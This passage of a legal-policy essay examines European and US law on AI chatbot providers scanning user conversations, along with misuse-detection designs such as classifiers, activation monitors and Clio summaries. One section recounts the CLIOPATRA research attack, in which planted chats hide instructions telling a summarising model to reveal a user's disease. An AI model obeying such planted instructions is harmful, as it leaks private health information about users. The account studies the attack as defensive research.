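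*Podchasov* concerned a Russian law that required messaging services to store the content of all messages for six months and the traffic data for a year, and to help the security services decrypt them. In 2017 the security service demanded that Telegram provide the means to read the encrypted chats of six accounts. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained that the company could not comply without weakening the encryption for everyone.

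The European Court of Human Rights agreed with him. It found the storage duty extremely broad and criticised letting the security services access the data directly without showing the company a judge's authorisation. It also found the duty to decrypt disproportionate, because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users, including people who posed no threat. Russia had left the Convention by then, but the European Audiovisual Observatory considers the ruling highly relevant for all the remaining states.

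### How could these judgments reach a private provider?

These cases are hard to apply to AI companies mainly because they are about states. The Charter, like the Convention, binds public authorities, in its case the EU's institutions and the member states when they apply EU law. Telegram and the French internet companies appear in these judgments because a law required them to act, whereas an AI company may decide for itself to scan conversations. The English judge in Malone's case reasoned that people may do whatever no law prohibits, which was wrong for the police but is roughly the right starting point for a company.

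One way around the obstacle is the state's positive obligation to protect people from each other, which was the basis on which the Strasbourg court decided *Bărbulescu*. As Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen explain, the court has deliberately avoided a general theory of how far this obligation extends. A chatbot user relying on it would first have to lose in the national courts and then bring a complaint against the state. Even if the user won, the judgment would not order the provider to stop monitoring.

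Positive obligations can also favour monitoring. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish confidentiality rules prevented the police from identifying that person. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy. In *Podchasov*, it relied on this case to note that the privacy of internet users must sometimes yield to the prevention of crime. A state that prohibited all misuse detection might therefore breach Article 8 too.

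The Charter offers a more promising route because judges use it to interpret the GDPR, which does bind companies. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU Court relied on Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter when it held that a search engine may have to remove links to pages about a man's old debts. A court weighing a provider's legitimate interests against its users' rights could similarly draw on the surveillance cases and ask how many people the classifier affects, how quickly the provider deletes harmless results and whether a person checks the flags.

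The 2025 judgments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and *Russmedia* support this argument, because both imposed demanding GDPR duties on private companies. The duty to explain automated scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* closely resembles what the EU Court had required for airline passengers. But neither case was about monitoring private conversations, so they don't settle the argument.

This case law applies most directly when the state requires the monitoring. In *Podchasov*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Telegram's storage of messages was attributable to Russia because the law required it. If a European country ordered chatbot providers to search all conversations for signs of violence, or to keep records, users could rely on nearly all the case law described above. In *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), the campaign group EDRi expected the European Commission to propose new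 rules in 2026 on retaining traffic data, and considered the file-sharing judgment significant for those rules.

Encouragement by the state is harder to classify than a legal duty. In *M.M. v. the Netherlands* (2003), the police suggested that a woman record her telephone calls with a lawyer and helped her do it. The Strasbourg court treated this as an interference by the state, although she made the recordings herself. By analogy, a provider may be acting for the state if it watches a particular user at the police's request, but probably isn't if it improves its monitoring because ministers have criticised it in public.

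The EU's interim regulation on child abuse material falls in between, because it permits companies to scan but doesn't require them to. The Charter binds the EU legislature, so a court could test the regulation itself against the surveillance cases without deciding whether the companies are acting for the state.

### A company is not a state

There is a serious argument against applying these judgments to providers. A state can imprison people, who can't easily move to another one, whereas a provider can close their accounts. Users have also accepted the provider's terms of service, and if they dislike the monitoring, they can switch to a competitor or run an open model on their own computer. Article 16 of the Charter also protects the provider's freedom to conduct a business, which arguably includes the freedom not to help a customer commit fraud. Some scholars fear that human rights lose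 their value if they apply between private parties, according to Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen, who do not share this view.

Switching between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly changes who monitors a user's conversations, since all three do it. An open model is a real alternative, but only for people with suitable equipment and some technical skill. A provider can also prompt the authorities to act, as happened in the case of the man in Florida.

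German law takes an intermediate position. In a 2019 case about an online newspaper archive, the Federal Constitutional Court held that fundamental rights can bind a private company almost as strictly as the state, for instance if the company is dominant or provides the framework for public communication. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users is more likely to fit that description than a small start-up, but it still might not, because a private conversation with a model is not public communication.

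Some of the rules do not make sense for a company. A company has no national security to defend, and a duty to obtain independent approval before checking its own product for abuse would be hard to derive from the GDPR. The reasons behind the other rules apply to a provider almost as well as to a police force. A false match can harm an innocent person whoever owns the software, and reading a conversation is more intrusive than scoring it automatically. A judge applying the GDPR's balancing test could consider both points even though the provider is not a state.

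## How far does United States law let a provider read its users' conversations?

United States law lets a chatbot provider read its own users' conversations with few restrictions. It is stricter about who else may see them, and the police will normally need a warrant to make a provider hand them over. The provider faces more legal risk when its model runs behind another company's website, because some state laws may then treat it as an eavesdropper.

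### The Wiretap Act

The federal wiretap rule in the U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it an offence to intentionally intercept a communication or get someone else to do so. To intercept means to acquire the contents with a device, and most federal courts require this to happen while the message is in transit. A classifier that scores a prompt as it arrives arguably intercepts it, so the provider needs an exception.

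The most useful exception lets a party to a communication intercept it without telling anyone, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. OpenAI is very likely a party to a ChatGPT conversation, because its model writes the answers.

In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this exception to Gen Digital, whose browser tool checks whether websites are safe. According to Inside Class Actions (2025), the plaintiffs called themselves the company's users and could not explain how the tool would work without the company receiving their browsing data. A chatbot also cannot work unless the company receives the user's prompt. The exception covers the whole company and does not limit which employees may read the conversations.

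The Act also allows interception if one party consents. If a bank runs its customer service on a provider's model, the bank can consent to the provider's monitoring under federal law, even if the bank's customer has never heard of the provider.

Another exception covers companies that provide an electronic communication service and intercept messages in the ordinary course of their business. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a case against RingCentral, whose telephone service used AI to transcribe and analyse patients' calls to dental clinics. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim because the analysis was essential to what RingCentral sold. The court distinguished this from cases in which companies had used intercepted messages to target advertising.

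Misuse detection falls between these examples. A chatbot can answer without it, but unlike advertising, it protects the service. A court that accepts any legitimate business purpose would probably allow it, but one that asks for a closer link between the interception and the service might want evidence that the provider could not safely run the model without monitoring.

### When the chatbot is on another company's website

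Several states require the consent of everyone in the conversation. The most often litigated of these laws is the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which was written with telephone taps in mind. A successful plaintiff receives $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damage if that is more, and does not have to prove any harm (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, 2026, *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand*). Section 631 prohibits a third party from reading a message in transit without everyone's consent.

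A party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, so a provider that runs its own chatbot has a good defence in California too. But when a customer writes to a bank's chatbot, the parties are the customer and the bank. The company that supplies the model may be a third party, and California judges use two tests to decide whether it is.

Under the "extension test", the supplier is not a third party if it acts only as the bank's tool, like a tape recorder, and does not use the conversation for itself. Under the "capability test", the supplier is a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. Goodwin (2025) traces the capability test to a 2023 decision, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*.

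The leading AI case is *Ambriz v. Google*. Google sells businesses a product that answers customers' calls with a virtual agent, or helps human agents by transcribing the call and suggesting replies. People who had phoned companies that used the product sued Google. Google argued that its contracts barred it from using the calls without the business's permission, and that it had not done so.

In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains why. One clause of section 631 already covers the use of intercepted information, so the judge saw no reason to read a use requirement into the others. Google's terms let it use the calls if the business agreed, which was enough to suggest that it was capable of using them. The judge also rejected the argument that the software,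 which is not a "person", had done the listening.

Other judges have followed. One decision concerned an AI assistant that took telephone orders for Domino's (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025), and another, in November 2025, concerned the call-analysis company Invoca. All these rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so none found that a company had broken the law.

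Safety monitoring weakens the provider's position under either test, because a provider that runs its own misuse classifiers on a bank's chats is actually using the conversations for its own purposes, not just able to. A plaintiff would probably cite Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which covers business customers too. The provider could reasonably reply that it also protects the bank by catching fraudsters, but the cases above give this argument little support because they concerned customer service and call analysis. SB 690, a bill to exempt commercial business purposes, passed the California Senate unanimously but had stalled in the Assembly by April 2026.

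Suppliers do better when a court looks at the evidence. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a customer claimed that Salesforce, which helped run the shoe company's website chat, had read her messages. The Ninth Circuit (2025) ruled for Converse in a non-precedential decision. Fisher Phillips reports that there was no proof Salesforce had read or tried to read any messages, and that being able to read them was not enough. Inside Class Actions (2026) describes a similar claim that failed, in which the plaintiff's expert had examined only what the supplier could do on its own website. This defence would not help a provider that publicly describes how it scans conversations.

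A better defence may be the requirement that the reading happen "in transit". *Appellate Guidance Needed On California Chatbot Litigation* (Stiehl, Canter and Ferver, 2025) reports that in April 2025 a judge ruled for the insurer Prudential because the supplier's employees could open the messages only later. By that reasoning, a reviewer who opens a flagged chat the next morning does not violate section 631, but a classifier that scores each message on arrival might. European courts, by contrast, regard human reading as more intrusive than automated scanning. A supplier could reduce its risk in California by scanning stored conversations in batches, but it would then detect urgent threats later.

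*The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that the capability test may not survive *Popa v. Microsoft*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling that routine website tracking had not harmed the plaintiff enough for a federal lawsuit. The argument is weaker for conversations than for shopping data, because the judge in the RingCentral case found that secret listening was a sufficient injury. Plaintiffs who fail this federal requirement can often sue in state court instead.

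The bank may also be liable if it helped the supplier. In a case against the supermarket chain Kroger, however, the judge required proof that the company knew its supplier was breaching a duty to visitors, and the plaintiff could not show this. In a case against Ford, the supplier's own advertising about how it used visitors' data was enough to let the claim proceed. A bank can avoid most of these problems by asking customers to agree before they type. The notice should name the provider and mention its monitoring, because Loring and colleagues warn that "this chat may be recorded" may be too vague.

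### Reading is free, disclosure is not

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers messages once a company has stored them. Its two categories of provider reflect the computer industry of 1986. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, as e-mail does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as companies then did for businesses that could not afford a large computer.

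The Act makes it a crime to break into stored communications but exempts conduct the service provider has authorised, according to the text published by Combs Waterkotte. A provider can therefore authorise its own staff or software to read stored conversations. The exemption requires no balancing test and no special reason for reading data about health or religion, so it is much more permissive than the GDPR.

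The law treats disclosure differently from reading. Section 2702, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, forbids both kinds of provider to knowingly reveal the contents of communications to "any person or entity". That covers disclosure to a newspaper, an advertiser or a lawyer with a civil subpoena, as well as to the police. Exceptions include consent, protecting the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies. Section 2703 sets out how the government can compel disclosure.

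The ban protects chatbot users only if their prompts are communications and the provider is one of the two kinds of service. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue that the Act already protects prompts. Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado directed Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years. In a passage quoted in Stanford lecture slides, they point out that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly and knew that people would upload data for their own use, so a prompt counts even though no one else receives it.

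*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, a version of a lecture the lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn gave in March 2026, argues from case law that prompts and answers are contents and that AI companies are one or both kinds of provider. For more than 20 years, judges have treated the data that pass between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end, and some have treated search queries as contents.

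Pfefferkorn also finds some support in government practice. In 2025, a federal agent seeking a user's data from OpenAI cited the SCA but did not specify which kind of provider OpenAI was. She admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot.

Pfefferkorn argues that a prompt is a communication, as do Pell and Salgado, and they are probably right. Whether the law covers the chatbot provider is less certain. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was neither an electronic communication service nor a remote computing service, although customers sent it information through its website. A chatbot company is closer to a remote computing service than an airline is, because it sells the processing of users' text.

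The Act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the company keeps it solely to provide storage or processing, and is not authorised to access it for other services. A provider that also uses conversations to train models may not meet that condition. In July 2024 a California appeals court applied similar reasoning to Snap and Meta, because they could use their customers' content for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the ruling gutted the statute's protections. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. If this reasoning prevails, users could lose their protection against disclosure because the provider has a right to read their conversations.

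The provider's status as a party to the conversation could also weaken the ban on disclosure. Section 2702 allows disclosure if the sender or an "intended recipient" consents. A provider would argue under the Wiretap Act that it is the recipient of every prompt, and it could then try to consent on its own behalf. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, since it would make the ban nearly useless for chatbots, but the statute's wording gives it some support.

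If the SCA did not apply at all, this federal ban would not stop a provider from showing chats to anyone it chose. Users would have to rely on the provider's privacy policy, state law and general consumer protection rules.

### When a private search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment binds the government and not private companies. A provider that scans conversations for its own reasons does not violate the amendment, even if it then calls the police. But the Supreme Court held in *Skinner* (1989) that it also covers a private party who acts as an "instrument or agent" of the government.

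That case concerned federal rules on alcohol and drug tests for railway workers. Some tests were optional for the railways, but the Court still treated them as government searches, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that it preferred the railways to test. As in Europe, a provider would probably become the government's agent if the police asked it to watch a particular user. Detailed rules in which the government encouraged scanning and claimed a right to the results might have the same effect.

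Judges often ask whether the company was pursuing its own aims or mainly helping the police. American providers therefore have good reason to justify monitoring as protection for their own service and users. The EU Court's *Meta* judgment on legitimate interests gives them another reason to do so.

Even after a private search, the police normally need a warrant to look further than the private party did, because doing so is a new search. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called the authorities. An agent reopened the parcel without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the employees had already seen the contents and the agent was virtually certain to find nothing else of significance.

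### May the police open what only a machine has examined?

Hash-matching makes this rule hard to apply, because a company can report a matched file without anyone there having opened it.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an e-mail. AOL sent the whole e-mail to NCMEC, the clearing house for reports of child abuse material, where an analyst opened it and all the attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by future Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government body or at least an agent of the government, and that opening the e-mail and the three unmatched attachments went beyond AOL's search.

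*United States v. Wilson* (2021) raised the narrower question of whether the police may open the matched files themselves. Google's software matched four images that a man had attached to an e-mail, and Google reported them automatically. A Google employee had once looked at identical images, but nobody at Google had opened this man's files. A police officer in California opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for the man's account and home. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a new search because the officer learned exactly what the images showed, while Google's report had contained only a general label.

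The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) had reached the opposite result. Both courts reasoned that a hash match makes the file's contents so certain that an officer who opens it merely confirms the match. The Second Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

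The courts disagree mainly about whether a reliable match counts as a person having looked at the file. The argument in *Miller* is fairly strong for known images, since two different files almost never share a fingerprint by accident, and the defendant had not challenged the technology's reliability. The *Wilson* court answered that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so an employee who looks at someone else's copy has not searched the defendant's file.

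Neither *Reddick* nor *Miller* helps much when a classifier flags a conversation that no employee has read. The classifier estimates what a new conversation means, rather than matching it to one that someone has already examined. An officer who opened the conversation would therefore learn something new, such as whether it was a threat, a joke or a scene from a novel. Police anywhere in the country who receive an unread conversation with a score for "planned violence" would be wise to get a warrant, unless an emergency leaves no time for one.

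If a reviewer has read the flagged passage, however, the police may normally read it too. They should not read the rest of the user's conversations just because the provider attached them. Human review therefore makes a report easier to use, although many users would mind it more than any other part of monitoring. A provider that wants its reports to withstand a court challenge should have a person read the relevant messages and record which ones they read.

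### Do users keep any privacy in what they give a company?

A user can object to a government search only if the Fourth Amendment protects the conversation. For decades, the "third-party doctrine" suggested that it might not. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), not the hash-matching case of the same name, the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips he had given the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same idea to the telephone numbers a person dials.

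In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit declined to apply this literally, which would have let the police read anyone's e-mail by asking the company that stores it. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's e-mails from his internet provider without a warrant. As Best Lawyers summarises the decision, people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in such e-mails, and the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government take them without a warrant. Under some interpretations, the Act still allows warrantless access to messages that are more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened.

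In *Warshak*, the court suggested that users might lose their expectation of privacy from the government if their provider said it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their e-mails. Chatbot providers give users somewhat similar notices. In *Maher*, however, the Second Circuit held that Google's warning that it might review users' content did not end that expectation. That seems the better view, because users do not consent to a police search by expecting a provider to review their content, just as a hotel guest does not consent to one by expecting a cleaner.

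In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained records of the mobile phone masts that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to seven days of such records, because they revealed so much about a person's life and because phone users could hardly avoid producing them.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended this protection. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

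The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History and that two hours of data revealed little. Five justices rejected both arguments and held that the police had carried out a search, however short the period. They observed that almost everything people do on a smartphone gives information to some company, and that this does not mean they have agreed to share it with the government. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but reasoned that the location data were Chatrie's property. Three justices dissented.

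*Chatrie* is about location, so it does not settle the status of chatbot conversations. But the majority compared Location History to e-mails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even if Google stores them. A saved chat is much like these records and may reveal more than a map of someone's movements.

A court that follows *Carpenter* and *Warshak* will probably require a warrant for the contents of a chat. The government could argue that chats differ from the location data in *Carpenter*, which the Court described as "not truly shared", in the sense that users do not want a company to see or use them. People who write to a chatbot do want the company's model to use their words. But people also want an e-mail company to process their messages, and *Warshak* protects those. OpenAI's policy already requires a warrant before it discloses content to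 American police.

### Warrants for everyone who typed a given prompt

Investigators use an ordinary warrant to get a named suspect's data, but they use a reverse warrant to find out who produced particular data. Geofence warrants are one kind of reverse warrant. Another is the keyword warrant, which investigators use to learn from a search engine who searched for certain words. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, expects a new kind, the "reverse prompt warrant".

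The first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT data came from an undercover agent's investigation of the administrator of several child abuse sites. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. According to heise online's *Precedent*, one prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant required OpenAI to identify the account and hand over details of its other conversations, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet.

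Pfefferkorn considers that warrant acceptable. The agent already had strong evidence against the person he was chatting with, and only one account was likely to have received those particular long answers. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who had asked how much antifreeze kills a person might identify a poisoner, but also crime writers, nursing students and parents whose child had just drunk some.

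*Chatrie* makes it harder for the government to argue that it needs no warrant for such a list, but the Court did not decide whether a judge may issue one. A valid warrant requires probable cause (good reason to think the search will find evidence of a crime) and a precise description of what the police may search. Chatrie's lawyers compared the first step of the geofence search to the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. The government answered that it had good reason to believe Google's database would help solve the robbery. The majority left this dispute to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion that Justice Sotomayor joined, thought at least the later steps were invalid because the police had chosen which users to examine more closely without going back to a judge.

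A reverse prompt warrant would be easier to defend if it covered an unusual prompt and a short period, and if a judge had to approve each name before the provider revealed it. The provider would still have to search everyone's conversations to find the matches. Justice Gorsuch's opinion treats that step as a search in itself, because the government has made the company look through its users' data. His reasoning resembles that of the German number-plate ruling.

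State law may add protection, but it may not keep evidence out of court. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court considered a warrant for Google's records of everyone who had searched for the address of a Denver house before an arson attack killed five people there. The court found that users have a protected interest in their search history, but it let prosecutors use the results because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

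The provider may therefore be the user's best protection at first. OpenAI requires requests to identify accounts "unambiguously", and a demand for data on everyone who typed a certain question does not meet that requirement. But Pfefferkorn notes that nobody outside the company knows how it will apply this policy if a judge has signed a warrant for that data.

Google's experience suggests that police demand for user data can grow quickly. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A chatbot provider that wanted to keep looking for misuse across stored conversations could not easily move them to users' devices. Its classifiers could also make broad requests simpler, because the police could ask for every account flagged for a certain kind of violence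 without guessing what the users typed.

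## How can misuse detection work within these limits?

In Europe, a provider's misuse detection is most likely to be legal if it searches only for grave harms and uses software to remove most false alarms before anyone reads a conversation. This approach misses some dangerous users, but probably fewer than critics fear, because reviewers with too many false alarms to check miss dangerous users too. American law requires much less of a provider that monitors its own chatbot, so most of these choices are voluntary in the United States.

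### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them are dangerous, for example because the user is planning an attack. A fast classifier catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces about 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

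The provider then runs a slower, more thorough classifier on the flagged conversations. It keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the fast classifier's.

| Per day | Fast classifier only | Both classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | under 1% | about 45% |
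| Dangerous conversations missed | 100 | 190 |

If staff read every flagged conversation, the slow classifier cuts their reading from about 101,000 conversations a day to about 1,810. At five minutes each, that takes 19 full-time reviewers instead of more than 1,000. But with the slow classifier, the system misses 90 more dangerous conversations a day.

That drawback is real only if the provider could have read all 101,000 conversations. If it has only 19 reviewers and they pick at random from the conversations the fast classifier flags, they will find about 16 dangerous ones a day. With both classifiers, the same reviewers will find 810 a day.

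The result depends heavily on the two classifiers making independent errors, and violent fiction may well fool both. If the slow one kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, reviewers would read about 20,000 harmless conversations a day, and fewer than 4% of the flags would be right. The result also depends on how common the harm is. With 100 dangerous conversations a day instead of 1,000, only about 7% of the flags would be right, even if the slow classifier kept just 1% of the false ones.

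### Is the reading necessary and proportionate?

A provider that could use the slow classifier would struggle to convince a data protection authority that its staff need to read 100,000 harmless conversations a day, but it could much more easily defend reading 1,810. The EU Court of Justice allowed governments to check airline passengers, under certain conditions, even though at least five out of six matches were wrong. A system in which almost half the flags are right compares well with that, but a private conversation usually reveals more than a flight booking.

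The slow classifier reduces the intrusion but does not end it. Software still analyses all 100 million conversations, and people still read about 365,000 harmless ones a year. Someone who has ten harmless conversations a day would trigger the fast classifier three or four times a year on average, but the chance of a reviewer reading any of their conversations would be less than 4% a year. These averages are misleading because false flags fall mostly on people with unusual interests or jobs, such as crime writers, nurses and security researchers.

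A provider should do this calculation separately for each harm, because the same error rates would not justify every search. Reading 1,000 harmless conversations to find 810 planned attacks may pass the GDPR's balancing test, but reading as many to find 810 requests for sexual fiction probably would not.

Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each looking for a specific type of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company could therefore send possible threats to a reviewer and rely on the model to refuse requests for explicit stories.

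### Blocking an answer without reading the conversation

Some misuse can be detected without a human reader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on models released in July, describes a two-tier system for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about one of these subjects. If it is, a reasoning model compares the chatbot's response with a list of threats and blocks the response if the risk is high.

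OpenAI gave its two more capable GPT-5.6 models classifiers that monitor internal activations, the numerical values a model computes as it writes. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while another program checks it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for a more powerful model released in September.

Blocking a response is easier to justify than human review, because a wrongly blocked user loses an answer but does not have a stranger reading the conversation. It works well when the danger comes from what the model would supply, such as help with making a toxin. It helps much less with a user who already has a gun and is only talking about using it.

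### Watching some users more closely

European courts prefer targeted surveillance, but a provider can't know in advance which new user is dangerous. It can start with a light check of everyone, then look more closely at accounts that seem suspicious. OpenAI may give accounts that reach certain risk thresholds deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. For Astra, it also refuses more requests from higher-risk accounts and gives its monitoring systems more context about those accounts.

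This spares most users the closer scrutiny, but mistaken flags can accumulate. A security researcher who triggers one every week may look more suspicious than an attacker who asked a single careful question. OpenAI admits that enforcement against whole accounts is imprecise, because the same knowledge can be used for attack and defence. It offers verified researchers a separate programme with fewer restrictions, but they give up their anonymity to join.

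When a chatbot runs inside another company's product, a wrong decision about misuse could affect all of that company's customers. OpenAI lets businesses attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person. To protect privacy, the identifier should be a code that only the business can link to a name.

### What providers publish, and what they leave out

OpenAI reports that in a test, its two-tier system found 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The test was deliberately difficult and included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from the company's own investigators and synthetic examples.

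OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate with these figures. A system that finds 94.8% of dangerous cases might wrongly flag 100 conversations a day or a million, and the legal assessment depends largely on that number.

OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the strengths and limits of an open model that applies a written policy to a piece of text. The model's F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were between 79% and 83% on two moderation tests. OpenAI found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better. It also warned that the model can be slow and expensive to run, which is a reason to screen text with a faster classifier first.

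Anthropic's figures mostly cover bans. The company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each half of 2025, compared with more than 10% in the first half of 2026. The published figures do not show why the rate rose. The classifiers may have become less accurate, the people handling appeals may have become more generous, or the mix of bans may have changed.

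Anthropic's transparency page does not give the number of conversations flagged, the number read by staff, or the error rate for each kind of harm. The company's report under the EU's Digital Services Act covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law. OpenAI's April and May 2026 explanations of its review process describe the methods but also omit these figures. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the calculation in the worked example for either company.

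Reports of child abuse material are easier to count, but the counts are still ambiguous. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, but between those periods it added classifiers to its hash-matching and changed what it counts. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image.

### Summaries of grouped conversations

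A provider can reduce how many conversations its staff read by showing them summaries of many conversations instead. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Anthropic. A language model first extracts a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. The system groups similar conversations, and another model writes a title and a short description for each group. Analysts can browse thousands of groups without opening any chats.

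Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs the model to omit private information, first from the notes on each conversation and then from the group descriptions. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private details. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final groups. In a test with 19,476 synthetic chats on known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

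Clio is most useful for detecting misuse spread over many accounts. It found requests from a large set of accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they formed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also found accounts that used the same complicated prompt to produce sexual role-play. Simple text matching would have missed several of these cases because the same meaning was expressed in different words.

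But Anthropic switches off two of the four protections when it uses Clio for safety. It keeps small groups in the results, skips the final privacy check and can link the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees can see these results and may then open the conversations. This makes sense, since a provider cannot ban a spam network without knowing which accounts belong to it, but the reassuring audit does not describe the version used for enforcement. A more cautious provider could leave all four protections on at first and identify accounts only in groups that look like abuse.

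A system that looks for patterns also cannot find isolated cases. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for detecting a single example of extreme misuse. Clio would probably have missed the man in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, grouping his conversation with many others about relationships.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later tested whether the summaries protect people. In *CLIOPATRA*, they attacked a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats. Their hypothetical attacker knew the victim's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker planted chats that resembled the victim's, one fewer than the minimum group size, so the system kept the group only if the victim's chat joined it. The planted chats contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the disease. The attack worked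 for up to 65% of the chats, and its answers were almost always right. It worked on fewer chats when there were more in the system.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers about several countermeasures it was exploring. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that gave outside researchers access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that outside testers had been unable to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations. They did not attack the live service, so the dispute is about how realistic the attack is. Still, a provider should not assume a published summary is anonymous just because a model was told to leave out names.

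*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. The system describes groups using only keywords that several conversations share. This should make attacks like CLIOPATRA much harder, but it also means the system can't be used to find a lone attacker, because it hides the influence of each conversation.

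### Scoring the model's answers

A provider can also examine what its model wrote instead of what the user typed. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues developed this approach at Microsoft for psychological harm. They argue that software cannot tell from a conversation whether a user has been harmed, but it can detect risky behaviour by the model. The behaviours they list include claiming to be conscious, presenting itself as better than human company and helping a user to spy on someone.

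Their best system resembles the one in the worked example. A classifier that needs little computing power picks out suspicious answers, and a language model judges them. On a test set that a person had labelled, 86% of the system's flags were right and it found 76% of the risky answers. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, this classifier reduced the language model's work by 97.1%.

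The test set contained a far higher share of risky answers than real traffic would, so a provider should not expect 86% of its flags to be right in daily use. In the real conversations, the researchers checked only the flagged answers, so they could not estimate how many risky answers the system had missed.

OpenAI's test gives a rough idea of how much less misuse this method might detect. Its monitor found 89.7% of the biology cases from the model's output alone, against 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, the figures were 79.8% and 80.6%. If the figures in each pair cover the same cases, ignoring the user's words would lower the detection rate by about five percentage points in biology and less than one in cybersecurity.

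Monitoring the AI's output has a legal advantage, because a provider's interest in checking its own product is clearly connected to its business. However, this protects privacy less than it seems to, because an answer about chemotherapy reveals the user's illness almost as clearly as the question did. The GDPR therefore still applies.

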